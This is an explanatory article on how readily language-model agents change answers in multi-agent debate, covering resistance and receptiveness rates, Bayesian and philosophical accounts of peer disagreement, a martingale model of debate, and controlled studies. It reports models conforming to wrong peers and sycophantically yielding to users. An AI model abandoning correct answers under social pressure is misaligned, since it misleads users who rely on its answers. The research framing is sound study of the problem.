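# How readily an AI agent should change its answer in group deliberation

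## What does it mean for an agent to be too easy or too hard to persuade?

In multi-agent debate, several instances of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers, and then keep or change their own over one or more rounds. Each instance is an agent, and the others are its peers. An agent's persuadability is how readily it replaces its answer with one that a peer has proposed. An agent is too hard to persuade if the discussion cannot correct its mistakes, and too easy to persuade if it picks up its peers' mistakes.

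The debate procedure goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which mostly used three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, debating for two rounds. On 100 grade-school maths problems, a single agent scored 77%, a majority vote among agents that never talked scored 81%, and debate scored 85%, with an uncertainty of about four points on each figure. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain in three-agent debates on three small models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B). Debate beat a vote on the first answers by at most 1.2 percentage points, and it produced more unanimous wrong answers than a control in which the agents reconsidered alone.

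### One debate, and two ways to spoil it

One question in the 2023 experiments is about a cube with a positive integer on each face. Each corner is labeled with the product of the three faces that meet there, and the eight products add up to 1001. What is the sum of the six face numbers? The options are A) 18, B) 13, C) 1001 and D) 31.

The answer is 31. The sum of the corner products factors into three brackets, each the sum of two opposite faces. Since 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13 and each bracket is at least 2, the brackets must be 7, 11 and 13, which add up to 31.

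The debate went like this:

1. Each agent answered alone. The first chose A, the second C and the third D.
2. Each agent then received the other two responses, reasoning included, with a request for an updated answer.
3. All three agents now chose D.
4. The group's answer is the majority answer after the last round, here D by three votes to none. A vote on the first answers would have been a three-way tie.

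Suppose instead that the first two agents say 18, and only the third says 31 and shows the factoring. The third agent might see that it is outnumbered and switch to 18. The vote would have gone to 18 anyway, but now no agent is left to present the correct solution in the next round. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were most likely to drop a correct answer when no peer agreed with them.

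In the other version, the third agent keeps its answer, but its two peers read the factoring and still answer 18. The group is wrong again, this time despite having seen a sound correction. If either peer had switched, the vote would have gone the other way.

Real models show both faults in fairly extreme form. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) asked models a multiple-choice question, showed them the bare answers of six simulated peers, and asked again. When all six peers agreed on the same wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers. Gemma-2-9B was too hard to persuade, correcting only 5.0% of its wrong answers when all six peers gave the right one.

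A single label such as "pliable" or "stubborn", or a single number for persuadability, would hide the difference between how often wrong peers mislead a model and how often correct peers correct it. Gemma-2-9B was the hardest to mislead of the four models in the experiment, but it still gave up 18.4% of its correct answers when six peers gave wrong ones. Wrong peers misled it more than three times as often as correct peers corrected it, though some of the gap may be because the questions it had missed were probably harder for it.

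### Resistance and receptiveness

An agent that reads its peers can end up in one of these places:

- **Correct to wrong**, a harmful change.
- **Wrong to correct**, a beneficial change.
- **Wrong to another wrong answer.**
- **Unchanged**, whether right or wrong.

A change from one wrong answer to another is easy to overlook. Du and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a puzzle about a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, for a total of 595 gems. One agent first answered 225. After reading a peer's correct solution, it fixed its count of the rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 in the next round. Accuracy does not register the step from 225 to 560, although the agent had accepted half of the correction.

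Two rates summarise the transitions that affect accuracy. **Resistance** is the share of initially correct answers that are still correct after the agent has seen its peers' answers. **Receptiveness** is the share of initially wrong answers that are correct afterwards. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) defined both measures for their KAIROS benchmark in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, where they call receptiveness "utility". *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already used a similar pair for a single model that rechecks its own work, with a "Confidence Level" for keeping right answers and a "Critique Score" for fixing wrong ones.

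Take an agent that answers 100 questions and gets 70 right on its own. It then reads its peers and answers again:

| | Correct afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct at first** | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| **Wrong at first** | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| **Total** | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Its resistance is 63/70, or 0.90, and its receptiveness is 9/30, or 0.30.

Models also change their answers when someone merely asks them to think again, so neither rate proves that the peers caused the changes. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took questions on which five GPT-4o agents disagreed and had each agent reconsider without seeing any peer's response. About 37% of the answers changed. To attribute a change to the discussion, a study therefore needs a matched control run in which the agent reconsiders alone.

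### What the two rates do to accuracy

After the discussion, an agent's correct answers come from two places: the ones it had right and kept, and the ones it had wrong and fixed. If A is its starting accuracy, then

new accuracy = A × resistance + (1 − A) × receptiveness.

For the agent in the table, this is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72. Per 100 questions, the agent corrected nine wrong answers and abandoned seven right ones, for a net gain of two points.

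Song and colleagues state this formula, and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) states it using the terms in its title. Because the formula is an accounting identity, it holds exactly for any set of questions with answers recorded before and after deliberation, but it predicts nothing about new questions unless the two rates carry over.

Subtracting A from both sides gives the net change:

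change = (1 − A) × receptiveness − A × (1 − resistance).

The first term is what the agent gains and the second is what it loses. Discussion pays when the first is larger, which means when

receptiveness > A / (1 − A) × (1 − resistance).

The fraction A / (1 − A) is the number of right answers the agent starts with for each wrong one, and it climbs steeply:

| Starting accuracy | A / (1 − A) | Receptiveness needed if resistance is 0.90 |
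|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 19 | out of reach |

An agent that starts at 0.70 accuracy and loses a tenth of its right answers has to fix just under a quarter of its wrong ones to break even. At the same loss rate, an agent that starts at 0.90 has to fix nine tenths of its wrong answers, and one that starts at 0.95 would end up less accurate even if it fixed them all. Losing a tenth of right answers and fixing three tenths of wrong ones would raise the first agent's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.72 but lower the second's from 0.90 to 0.84.

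A strong agent benefits less than a weak one from being easy to persuade, because it has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to lose. Making an agent easier to persuade usually increases its receptiveness, the share of its errors it fixes, but lowers its resistance, the share of its correct answers it keeps. At a starting accuracy of 0.90, an agent must gain nine points of receptiveness to offset each point of resistance it loses. At 0.35, it needs only about half a point.

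Reitich's data show how large the effect can be. He gave one model a worked solution written by another and had it solve the same 500 arithmetic problems again:

| Model that answers | Starting accuracy | Resistance | Receptiveness | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, after reading Mistral | 0.838 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.674 |
| Mistral, after reading Llama 3.2 | 0.346 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.852 |

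Llama 3.2 lost 114 correct answers and started with only 81 wrong ones, so it could not have made up the loss however receptive it was. Part of the contrast with Mistral comes from the quality of the advice, since Mistral was reading a much better peer. But starting accuracy matters a great deal even when the rates are held fixed. With Llama's resistance and receptiveness and Mistral's starting accuracy of 0.346, the formula gives a final accuracy of about 0.51. That is a gain of 16 points, whereas Llama's own accuracy fell by 16 points at the same rates.

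A strong agent still has reason to listen to other agents. An agent that never changes its answer has a resistance of 1 and a receptiveness of 0, so deliberation leaves its accuracy unchanged. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) measures the effect of this policy on whole groups, counting changes in the majority answer of three agents instead of changes by one agent. Across 6,525 debates among copies of open models, always keeping the initial majority would have prevented 251 losses of a correct answer but also 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points.

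Whether an agent is "strong" also depends on the questions. A model that scores 0.90 on an exam may score 0.40 on its hardest chapter, where it is a weak agent and should be easier to persuade. Reitich similarly points out that the two rates depend on the whole set-up (the model, the instructions, the questions and the material it reads), not on the model alone.

The break-even point has a second meaning if an agent goes through many rounds at constant rates. Its accuracy then converges to

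receptiveness / (1 − resistance + receptiveness),

a result that *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives, question by question, for a model that repeatedly revises its own answer. With resistance 0.90 and receptiveness 0.30 the limit is 0.75. An agent that starts below 0.75 climbs towards it (0.70, 0.72, 0.732 and so on), and one that starts above it sinks. Real debates are unlikely to be so tidy, because the peers change their answers too. Wynn and colleagues saw agents that had held on to correct answers in the first round give way more often in the second.

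### Why did the answer change?

The formula treats all changes alike, whatever brought them about. The causes still matter, because they call for different remedies.

**Conformity** is adopting a peer's answer because others hold it, not because of the reasons they give. The agent that switches from 31 to 18 because it is outnumbered two to one is conforming.

**Sycophancy** is agreement with what a user believes or seems to want, even when the user is wrong. The term refers to how a model treats its user, not its peers, and researchers often trace the behavior to training that rewards responses people like. Some yielding that looks like sycophancy comes from uncertainty instead. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, sampled GPT-5.4's answer to each question 50 times and then had a user suggest a wrong alternative. On business questions, the model switched 13.9%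 of the time when its samples had all agreed and 29.9% when they had not.

**Persuasion by reasons** is a change of answer caused by the content of a peer's argument. For example, an agent reads a peer's factoring of 1001, sees that it works, and changes its answer to 31.

Hao and colleagues separated conformity from persuasion by running each agent three times from the same first answer: once with no peers, once with only the peers' answers, and once with the peers' answers and reasoning. They count a change as conformity if the agent keeps its answer with no peers but adopts a peer's answer after seeing the answers alone. If the agent changes its answer only after seeing the reasoning, they attribute the change to the reasoning.

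The first label is a little harsh, because agreement among four peers is evidence even if they explain nothing, and an agent that is unsure of itself may be right to follow them. *BASIL* (2025) raises the same objection to tests of sycophancy, since a prompt meant to apply pressure may also contain valid information that makes changing the answer rational. Persuasion by reasons also does not guarantee a better answer. Of the 487 cases in which GPT-4o changed its answer only after reading the reasoning, 146 changes were beneficial, 166 were harmful, and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another.

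Batra and colleagues measured the influence of reasoning and final answers more directly. They showed a model its peers' messages with one or the other removed, and recorded how far its preference shifted towards the peers' answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning accounted for 69% of the two effects combined. Yet in 65% of the cases where that model changed its answer during debate, it already favoured the new answer before writing any reasoning of its own. An agent's explanation for changing its answer is therefore weak evidence of why it changed.

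## When peers disagree, how far should an agent move in principle?

An agent should give up its answer when its peers' disagreement makes some other answer more likely to be correct. The amount of disagreement needed depends on how sure the agent was, how often its peers are right, and how independently they reached their answers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines all three.

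### Three dissenters and a switch

Suppose an agent is choosing between two options, A and B, and is 70% sure of A. Its odds on A are 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. Suppose also that each of its peers is right 60% of the time, whichever option is correct. A peer then answers B with probability 0.4 if A is correct and 0.6 if B is correct, so each independent peer that answers B multiplies the agent's odds on A by 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds.

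| Independent peers answering B | Odds on A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

The agent should still keep A after two dissenters, though only just, and switch after the third. A peer that answers A multiplies the odds by 3/2, which cancels one dissenter, so the decision depends only on how many more peers choose one answer than the other.

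Switching only when all the peers disagree improves accuracy slightly. Suppose an agent reads three peers' answers and its confidence is calibrated, meaning that the answers it is 70% sure of are right 70% of the time. If it switches only when all three dissent, its resistance is 0.936, its receptiveness is 0.216, and its accuracy on those answers rises from 0.70 to 0.72. If it switched whenever at least two dissented, its accuracy would fall to 0.648, below the 0.70 it would get by ignoring its peers.

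The threshold depends heavily on the agent's confidence and its peers' accuracy. An agent that is 90% sure should hold out until the sixth dissenter of this quality, while an agent that is 70% sure should yield to a single peer that is right 80% of the time. With four options instead of two, and wrong answers spread evenly over the other three, two peers who name the same alternative are enough, because they would seldom choose the same wrong answer by chance. That last result may not hold in practice, since models often share misconceptions.

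Now suppose two of the three dissenters copied the third. The three answers then provide only as much evidence as one, so the odds stay at 1.56 and the agent should keep its answer.

An agent seldom knows whether its peers reached their answers independently. Suppose there is some chance that its three dissenting peers effectively share one judgment, and that otherwise they are independent. If that chance is one in six, the probability of seeing all three dissent is 0.12 if A is correct and 0.28 if B is. This lowers the odds in favor of A from 2.33 to exactly 1, making the two answers equally likely. If the chance is more than one in six, the agent should keep its answer even though all three peers disagree.

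### Should another's judgment count as much as one's own?

In the example, the agent knew how accurate its peers were. Philosophers have mostly argued about a harder case, in which epistemic peers disagree. Epistemic peers are people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

On the equal-weight view, you should give an epistemic peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this view with an example of two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If you could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, then after enough disagreements you could be almost certain that you were the better judge, which Elga finds absurd. Your confidence that you are right should instead match what you would have assigned before thinking the question through, given the circumstances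 of the disagreement. Sometimes those circumstances favour you. If you work out your share of a modest dinner at $28 and your friend says $280, you can keep your figure, because you would have predicted in advance that a friend whose answer looked insane had probably made the mistake.

Two copies of one model with the same prompt are about as close to being epistemic peers as two agents can be. A copy has no reason to prefer its own answer merely because it produced it. If one other copy disagrees, it should be undecided, and in a group of five it should count its own answer as one vote in five, which amounts to following the majority. But Elga adds in a note that, with many peers, you must also consider how independently they reached their conclusions. Copies share their training and therefore many of their mistakes, so an agent that follows four of them should be less confident than if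 four independent agents had agreed.

The steadfast view allows an agent to keep its position. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that once you have thoroughly examined the evidence, the mere fact that an epistemic peer disagrees does not make it less rational to keep your belief. For Kelly, it matters who judged the evidence correctly. A 1976 proof by the economist Robert Aumann poses a challenge to this view. It shows that people who update by Bayes' rule, start from the same prior probabilities and know each other's opinions cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Kelly replies that the result depends entirely on the shared priors, so it covers only people who already agree on what any piece of evidence would show.

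That reply is weaker for copies of one model. They are not ideal Bayesian reasoners, but they have nearly the same priors, and much of their disagreement comes from random sampling. The steadfast view is still useful for them. In the cube puzzle, the copy that factored 1001 can keep its answer of 31 against two copies that say 18, because the factoring supports 31. The two in the majority should switch.

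Kelly later retreated from the strongest form of this view. The key case in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* is a mathematician who has a valid proof but hears from one colleague after another, each judging independently, that it is unsound. It would be unreasonable for the mathematician to remain practically certain of the proof, since anyone can make a mistake in checking. On this "total evidence" view, both the original evidence and the peers' opinions count. The opinions count for more as the number of independent peers grows, and with enough peers they far outweigh the original evidence.

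Kelly still rejects equal weight. One of his objections is that it would entitle two people who reason badly to their shared conclusion simply because they learned that they agree. This is a concern for anyone running several copies of the same model. He also insists that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and credits the philosopher Hartry Field with a point that applies exactly to copies. If you know that two people will respond to the same evidence in the same way, their agreement counts as one piece of evidence, even if neither influenced the other.

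So both camps would discount agreement among copies. They disagree about an agent that has reasoned correctly but cannot be sure that it has. Where an agent can check the reasoning, as with the factoring, the steadfast view seems right to give the check more weight than the number of agents on each side. An agent with only a hunch about a fact has little reason to hold firm. Kelly agrees that two people who saw different horses win a close race should both suspend judgment.

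### A debate that gains nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a debate in which agents simply count how many peers gave each answer, round after round, and proves that the agents' answers don't improve on average.

In this model, an agent has a count for each possible answer. The proportions represent its leanings, and the total represents how firmly it holds them. With a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, written (3, 2), it answers correctly with probability 3/5. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of answer probabilities. The agent draws one set from this distribution and then draws its answer from that set, so its chance of answering correctly averages 3/5. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent, including itself, that gave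 that answer.

The theorem's only condition is that the agents whose answers an agent reads must, on average, be as likely to answer correctly as it is. The agent's expected probability of answering correctly is then the same after the round as before. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is one example, since it goes up and down with no expected gain or loss.

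The proof is short. Let p be the agent's probability of answering correctly, S the total of its counts, and n the number of answers it reads. Its count for the correct answer is S × p. On average, n × p of the answers it reads are correct. Its expected new probability is therefore

(S × p + n × p) / (S + n) = p.

Take five identical agents with counts (3, 2), each reading all five answers:

| Correct answers in the round | Chance | New counts | New probability of a correct answer |
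|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.078 | (8, 2) | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.259 | (7, 3) | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.346 | (6, 4) | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.230 | (5, 5) | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.077 | (4, 6) | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.010 | (3, 7) | 0.30 |

The new probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, average 0.60, which is where the agents started. An agent's resistance here is 0.64 and its receptiveness is 0.54. It loses 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.216 in accuracy by abandoning right answers and gains 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.216 by correcting wrong ones, so it breaks even by counting votes.

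The theorem is about individual agents. A majority vote among the five is right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 66.7% of the time after one round. The vote gets slightly worse because all five agents add the same answers to their counts, so an unlucky first round pulls them all toward the wrong answer, and the lucky rounds don't quite make up for it. Adding voters would help far more than adding debate, since twenty-five such agents voting without debate would be right about 85% of the time.

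### Debate against a vote on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared the two procedures on arithmetic, grade-school maths, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two responses. They used groups of five agents and nine versions of debate, which differed in length and in whose responses each agent read.

| Average accuracy over the seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
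|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.721 | 0.620 |
| Best of the nine debates | 0.738 | 0.699 |
| Majority vote, no debate | 0.769 | 0.724 |

The vote beat debate on average with both models, but the Qwen result depends heavily on arithmetic, where the vote scored 0.99 and the debate setup with the best average scored 0.76. On the other six tasks combined, the two were practically level. With Llama, the vote's advantage was broader, and it beat the comparable debate on five of the seven tasks. With three GPT-4 agents, tested on four of the tasks, one round of debate scored within a point of the vote.

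This seems to contradict Du and colleagues, whose debates beat a vote. Part of the explanation is how answers were extracted from the agents' text. When Choi and colleagues scored Qwen's output on grade-school maths with the earlier study's extraction method, debate won by 0.75 to 0.67. When they had the agents state their final answers in a fixed format, which makes extraction more reliable, the vote won by 0.94 to 0.89.

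On most tasks, the average accuracy of the five agents barely changed between the first and fifth rounds of debate, as expected of a martingale. Formal logic was an exception, with Qwen's accuracy falling in every round, from 0.494 to 0.405. A martingale can move far on a single question, but over 126 questions the rises and falls should largely cancel.

The flat accuracy lines may also leave out an earlier drop. By the paper's numbering, they begin after the agents have read one another's answers once. Qwen's accuracy in arithmetic was 0.54 at that point, whereas a single Qwen agent, measured separately, scored 0.81. Most of the loss seems to have happened in the first exchange, and a theorem that predicts no change on average does not explain it.

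The researchers then biased the debate towards correct answers. In one version, an agent that had given the correct answer never changed it, which raised the average accuracy of five-round debates with Qwen from 0.708 to 0.829. No one could use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the answers, but it shows how much accuracy could improve if agents never abandoned a correct answer.

Two workable rules used the majority answer as a proxy for the correct answer. In the first, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority, and accuracy was 0.752. In the second, an agent adopted the majority answer 30% of the time, and accuracy was 0.758. Both beat ordinary debate, but neither reached the same model's 0.769 from voting without debate.

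### Which assumptions carry the proof?

The most important assumption is that correct and wrong answers are equally persuasive. The agents count answers and ignore arguments, so a sound derivation and a blunder each add one to the count. If each correct answer instead added 1.5 because its reasoning was more convincing, the expected probability of a correct answer in the worked example would rise from 0.60 to about 0.65 in one round. Anything else that makes correct answers more persuasive than wrong ones would also raise this probability, including confidence if the agents with correct answers are more confident.

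The agents also choose each answer with probability proportional to its count. An agent that instead adopted the majority answer of the first round would raise its accuracy from 60% to 68.3%, the same as the vote's. The exchange would help that agent, but the group would be no more accurate than if it had just voted.

The condition on peers matters too. It holds when identical agents all read one another, and when an agent reads only itself. It can fail when agents sit in a line or a ring and read only their neighbours, because they then see different answers and diverge. It also fails when a weak agent reads stronger ones. If one agent with counts (2, 3) and four with (4, 1) all read all five answers, the weak agent's expected accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.56, while each strong agent's falls from 0.80 to 0.76. The weak agent's gain equals the strong agents' combined loss, so the group's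 average stays at 0.72.

It stays there because all five agents hold their views equally firmly. If the strong agents instead have counts of (40, 10), they lean the same way but are ten times harder to move. They fall only to 0.79, the weak agent still rises to 0.56, and the average rises to about 0.75. A group gains from counting its members' answers when the more accurate members are also harder to persuade.

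The martingale proof does not require the agents' answers to be independent. If all five agents in the worked example always gave the same answer, their probability of being correct would swing more widely, rising to 0.80 six times in ten and falling to 0.30 the other four, but it would still average 0.60. Voting does need independence, because five agents that always agree are right only 60% of the time, and counting their votes cannot improve on that. Choi and colleagues' result is therefore less favourable to voting than it looks if copies of a model make the same mistakes. How much debating agents' errors overlap has to be measured.

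### Averaging, with and without an anchor

Older mathematical models of opinion describe persuadability as a weight. In the 1974 DeGroot model, each person holds a degree of belief between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of their own and other people's. If influence can reach everyone, the group ends in consensus. Three people who start at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and weight everyone equally all reach 0.6 after one step.

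The Friedkin-Johnsen model, from 1990, adds an anchor:

new belief = s × (average of the others' beliefs) + (1 − s) × (own initial belief),

where s is the person's susceptibility to influence. If s is 0.5 for all three, they settle at 0.72, 0.60 and 0.48. They have moved towards one another, but the disagreement never disappears.

Formulas of this general kind describe groups of language models fairly well. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) had networks of 48 agents, all built on 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models, judge medical statements over ten rounds. A formula using only an agent's current answer and the mix of answers across the population reproduced the rise and fall of agreement with over 90% fidelity, even when the agents had different specialist training. Predicting individual agents was harder, and agreement among agents does not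 show that their answers were accurate.

An anchor, meaning some weight that agents keep on their initial beliefs, makes the biggest difference when agents misread one another. Suppose misreading lowers the average each agent takes in by 0.02 every round. Without an anchor, the group drifts down by 0.02 a round, or 0.40 over 20 rounds. If agents give half their weight to their initial beliefs, the total drift levels off at 0.02, and if they give a tenth, it levels off at 0.18.

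Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, observed this in agents that communicated in natural language. They stored each agent's belief as a pair of counts outside the language model. The model put the agent's belief into a sentence or two and rated how strongly each comment the agent heard supported each side. A formula then used these ratings to update the counts. Twenty agents discussed whether an invented town should expand its railway or keep its roads, and each agent heard all the others in each of 20 rounds.

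The researchers controlled stubbornness through the size of an agent's starting counts, and had later evidence fade so that the starting belief kept a permanent pull. In the most pliable groups that belief kept only about 3% of the weight. Those groups started with an average belief of 0.50 in the railway, and should have ended near it:

| Language model | Where the pliable group ended |
|---|---|
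| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 |

The discussion contained no evidence for keeping the roads. With Llama, every comment sounded somewhat more pro-road than the speaker's belief, while with Claude only the pro-road comments sounded exaggerated. These small errors accumulated among agents that believed nearly everything they heard, until those agents were almost unanimous. The GPT models exaggerated in both directions, so most of their errors cancelled.

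In a second set-up, stubborn groups at the two extremes kept about 83% of their weight on their initial beliefs, with more pliable agents in between. The final beliefs stayed close to the Friedkin-Johnsen predictions with all four models. When the researchers stopped old evidence from fading, which left a running count much like Choi and colleagues', the initial beliefs gradually lost their influence and the same population moved to near-consensus.

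The experiment is good evidence about the update rule but weak evidence about how language models revise their answers, because a formula did all the updating. The question also had no right answer, and an anchor would have limited a correction as much as it limited the distortion.

### Stubbornness that keeps an alternative alive

Another argument for stubbornness is that it can keep a group from abandoning a good option too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulates communities of scientists who choose between competing methods. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better, and learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. A run of bad luck can make the better method look worse. If everyone hears about the bad results at once, they may all drop the method, and then nobody produces the results that would show it is better.

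Zollman (2007) found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, though it then takes longer to reach the correct conclusion. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that stubbornness can also make a community more reliable. If some scientists start with extreme beliefs, they keep testing an unpopular method long enough to evaluate it fairly, even when everyone sees all the results.

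Combining the two remedies hurts, because stubborn scientists who also hear little from their colleagues never receive enough contrary evidence to change their minds. The disagreement then lasts indefinitely, and the community fails to settle on the truth. Zollman concludes that the goal is transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then ends. A later review, *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argues that habit, noisy communication, sparse networks and many other mechanisms help groups in the same way.

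The case for limiting communication is weaker. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) argues that the benefit depends on the simulation's settings, and a real group rarely knows which settings match its own situation.

Zollman's scientists also run new experiments in every round, which most debating agents don't. An agent that keeps a minority answer alive helps its group only if somebody then does new work on it, such as checking a calculation or finding a better argument. If the agents merely count one another's answers again, delaying agreement doesn't help. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, where the agents had no outside source of new evidence, letting each one read only some of the others raised or lowered average accuracy by about a point at most.

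## How much do peers actually change answers, and is the change for the better?

Peers change fewer answers than a before-and-after count suggests, because much of the apparent effect of discussion comes from asking a model to answer twice. In controlled experiments, peers' corrections only slightly outnumber the errors they introduce.

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Gemini 1.5 Flash answered maths questions and was then told to "Think again" nine times, with no new information. Its accuracy fell from 40.7% to as low as 30.1%. Repeating the question nine times instead changed accuracy by less than three points, so most of the drop came from the request to reconsider. On a much harder exam, where GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10%, the "Think again" prompts raised accuracy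 by about two points.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 reasoning and maths questions and then, with no peer involved, challenged their answers with prompts such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" Some models abandoned correct answers under this pressure and others kept them, and the models' initial accuracy did not fully explain the difference.

### The no-peer control

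A no-peer control starts from the same first answer as the discussion and uses the same message with the peers' answers removed. Only the difference between the two runs can be attributed to the peers.

The prompts in the debate and the control have to be worded closely alike. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o its earlier answers to 198 graduate-level science questions. It changed 8.8% of the answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. If a study used "reconsider" in the debate and "answer again" in the control, changes caused by the wording would be attributed to the peers.

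Some answers change even without input from peers. Two fresh GPT-4o answers to the same science question differed 22.4% of the time, even with identical prompts and a sampling temperature of zero, a setting meant to make output repeatable.

### Five copies of GPT-4o on 1,040 disputed questions

Hao and colleagues had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The agents disagreed on 1,048 questions, and the analysis covers 1,040 of them, which makes 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Each agent then went through the three runs described earlier:

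| Condition | Answers that changed | Accuracy of individual agents |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | – | 36.9% |
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 42.2% |
| Seeing peers' answers | 46.8% | 44.5% |
| Seeing peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% |

Half the answers changed after debate and accuracy rose by nine points, but judging by the control, reconsidering alone accounts for more than half of both effects. These rates apply only to disputed questions, which are harder than average and on which a model is more likely to waver.

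To isolate the peers' influence, the researchers set aside the 1,923 answers that changed in the control. When agents saw their peers' answers but not the reasoning behind them, they switched to a peer's answer in 960 (29.3%) of the remaining 3,277 cases. Of those switches, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another, for a net gain of 54 correct answers.

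Even the 960 is only a rough count of the changes that peers caused. Another 581 answers changed in the control but stayed the same when the agent could see its peers, so peers seem to keep some agents from changing their answers as well as leading others to change. Taking both directions together, seeing the peers' answers produced 513 extra changes, about a tenth of all pairs. Each agent went through the control only once, so some of the movement in both directions is probably noise.

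### A correction needs a correct peer

Among the answers that remained after the control, GPT-4o agents gave up 20% of the right ones (295 of 1,466) and corrected 19% of the wrong ones (349 of 1,811). The second figure understates how readily they accept a correction, because in 891 of the wrong cases no peer had the right answer to adopt. In the other 920, agents corrected 38%.

This comparison still isn't fair, because an agent with the right answer usually has more peers on its side. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents with equal support:

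| Peers who share the agent's answer | Right answers dropped, peers' answers only | Wrong answers corrected, peers' answers only | Right answers dropped, with reasoning | Wrong answers corrected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |

The correction columns include only agents with at least one correct peer. Averaged over the same mix of peer support, agents that saw only their peers' answers corrected 33.1% of their own wrong answers and abandoned 24.4% of their right ones. When they also saw their peers' reasoning, these rates rose to 40.4% and 32.1%. GPT-4o is therefore more likely to switch to a correct answer than to a wrong one with the same support, so its choice depends on more than how many peers back each answer.

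The top row is the exception. An agent that alone had the right answer nearly always dropped it after reading the others' reasoning, even though a group most needs its dissenter in such cases. There were only 98 of these cases, and the questions must have been tricky, since all four other copies got them wrong.

In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues controlled the number of correct peers directly. They chose 250 questions on which a GPT-4o agent had given a wrong answer and kept it in the control, and then made up the answers of four peers:

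| Correct peers out of four | Agent's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

When only one peer was correct, the other three all gave the same wrong answer, and the agent seldom sided with the minority. Adding a second correct peer made by far the largest difference. Agents in real discussions rarely get that much help. Only 11.3% of those that had stood by a wrong answer in the control faced a majority of correct peers. An agent's measured receptiveness therefore depends heavily on who else is in the group, and a low figure may only mean that nobody knew the answer.

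### Better agents, but no better group

Over all 4,900 questions, the groups performed as follows:

| Procedure | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.13% | 700 |
| Majority vote on first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after reconsidering alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing peers' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after seeing answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

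Full debate was exactly as accurate as solitary reconsideration but used 57% more tokens. Each method gave the right group answer in 107 cases where the other gave the wrong one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.59 to +0.59 points, so a large benefit from this kind of debate is unlikely.

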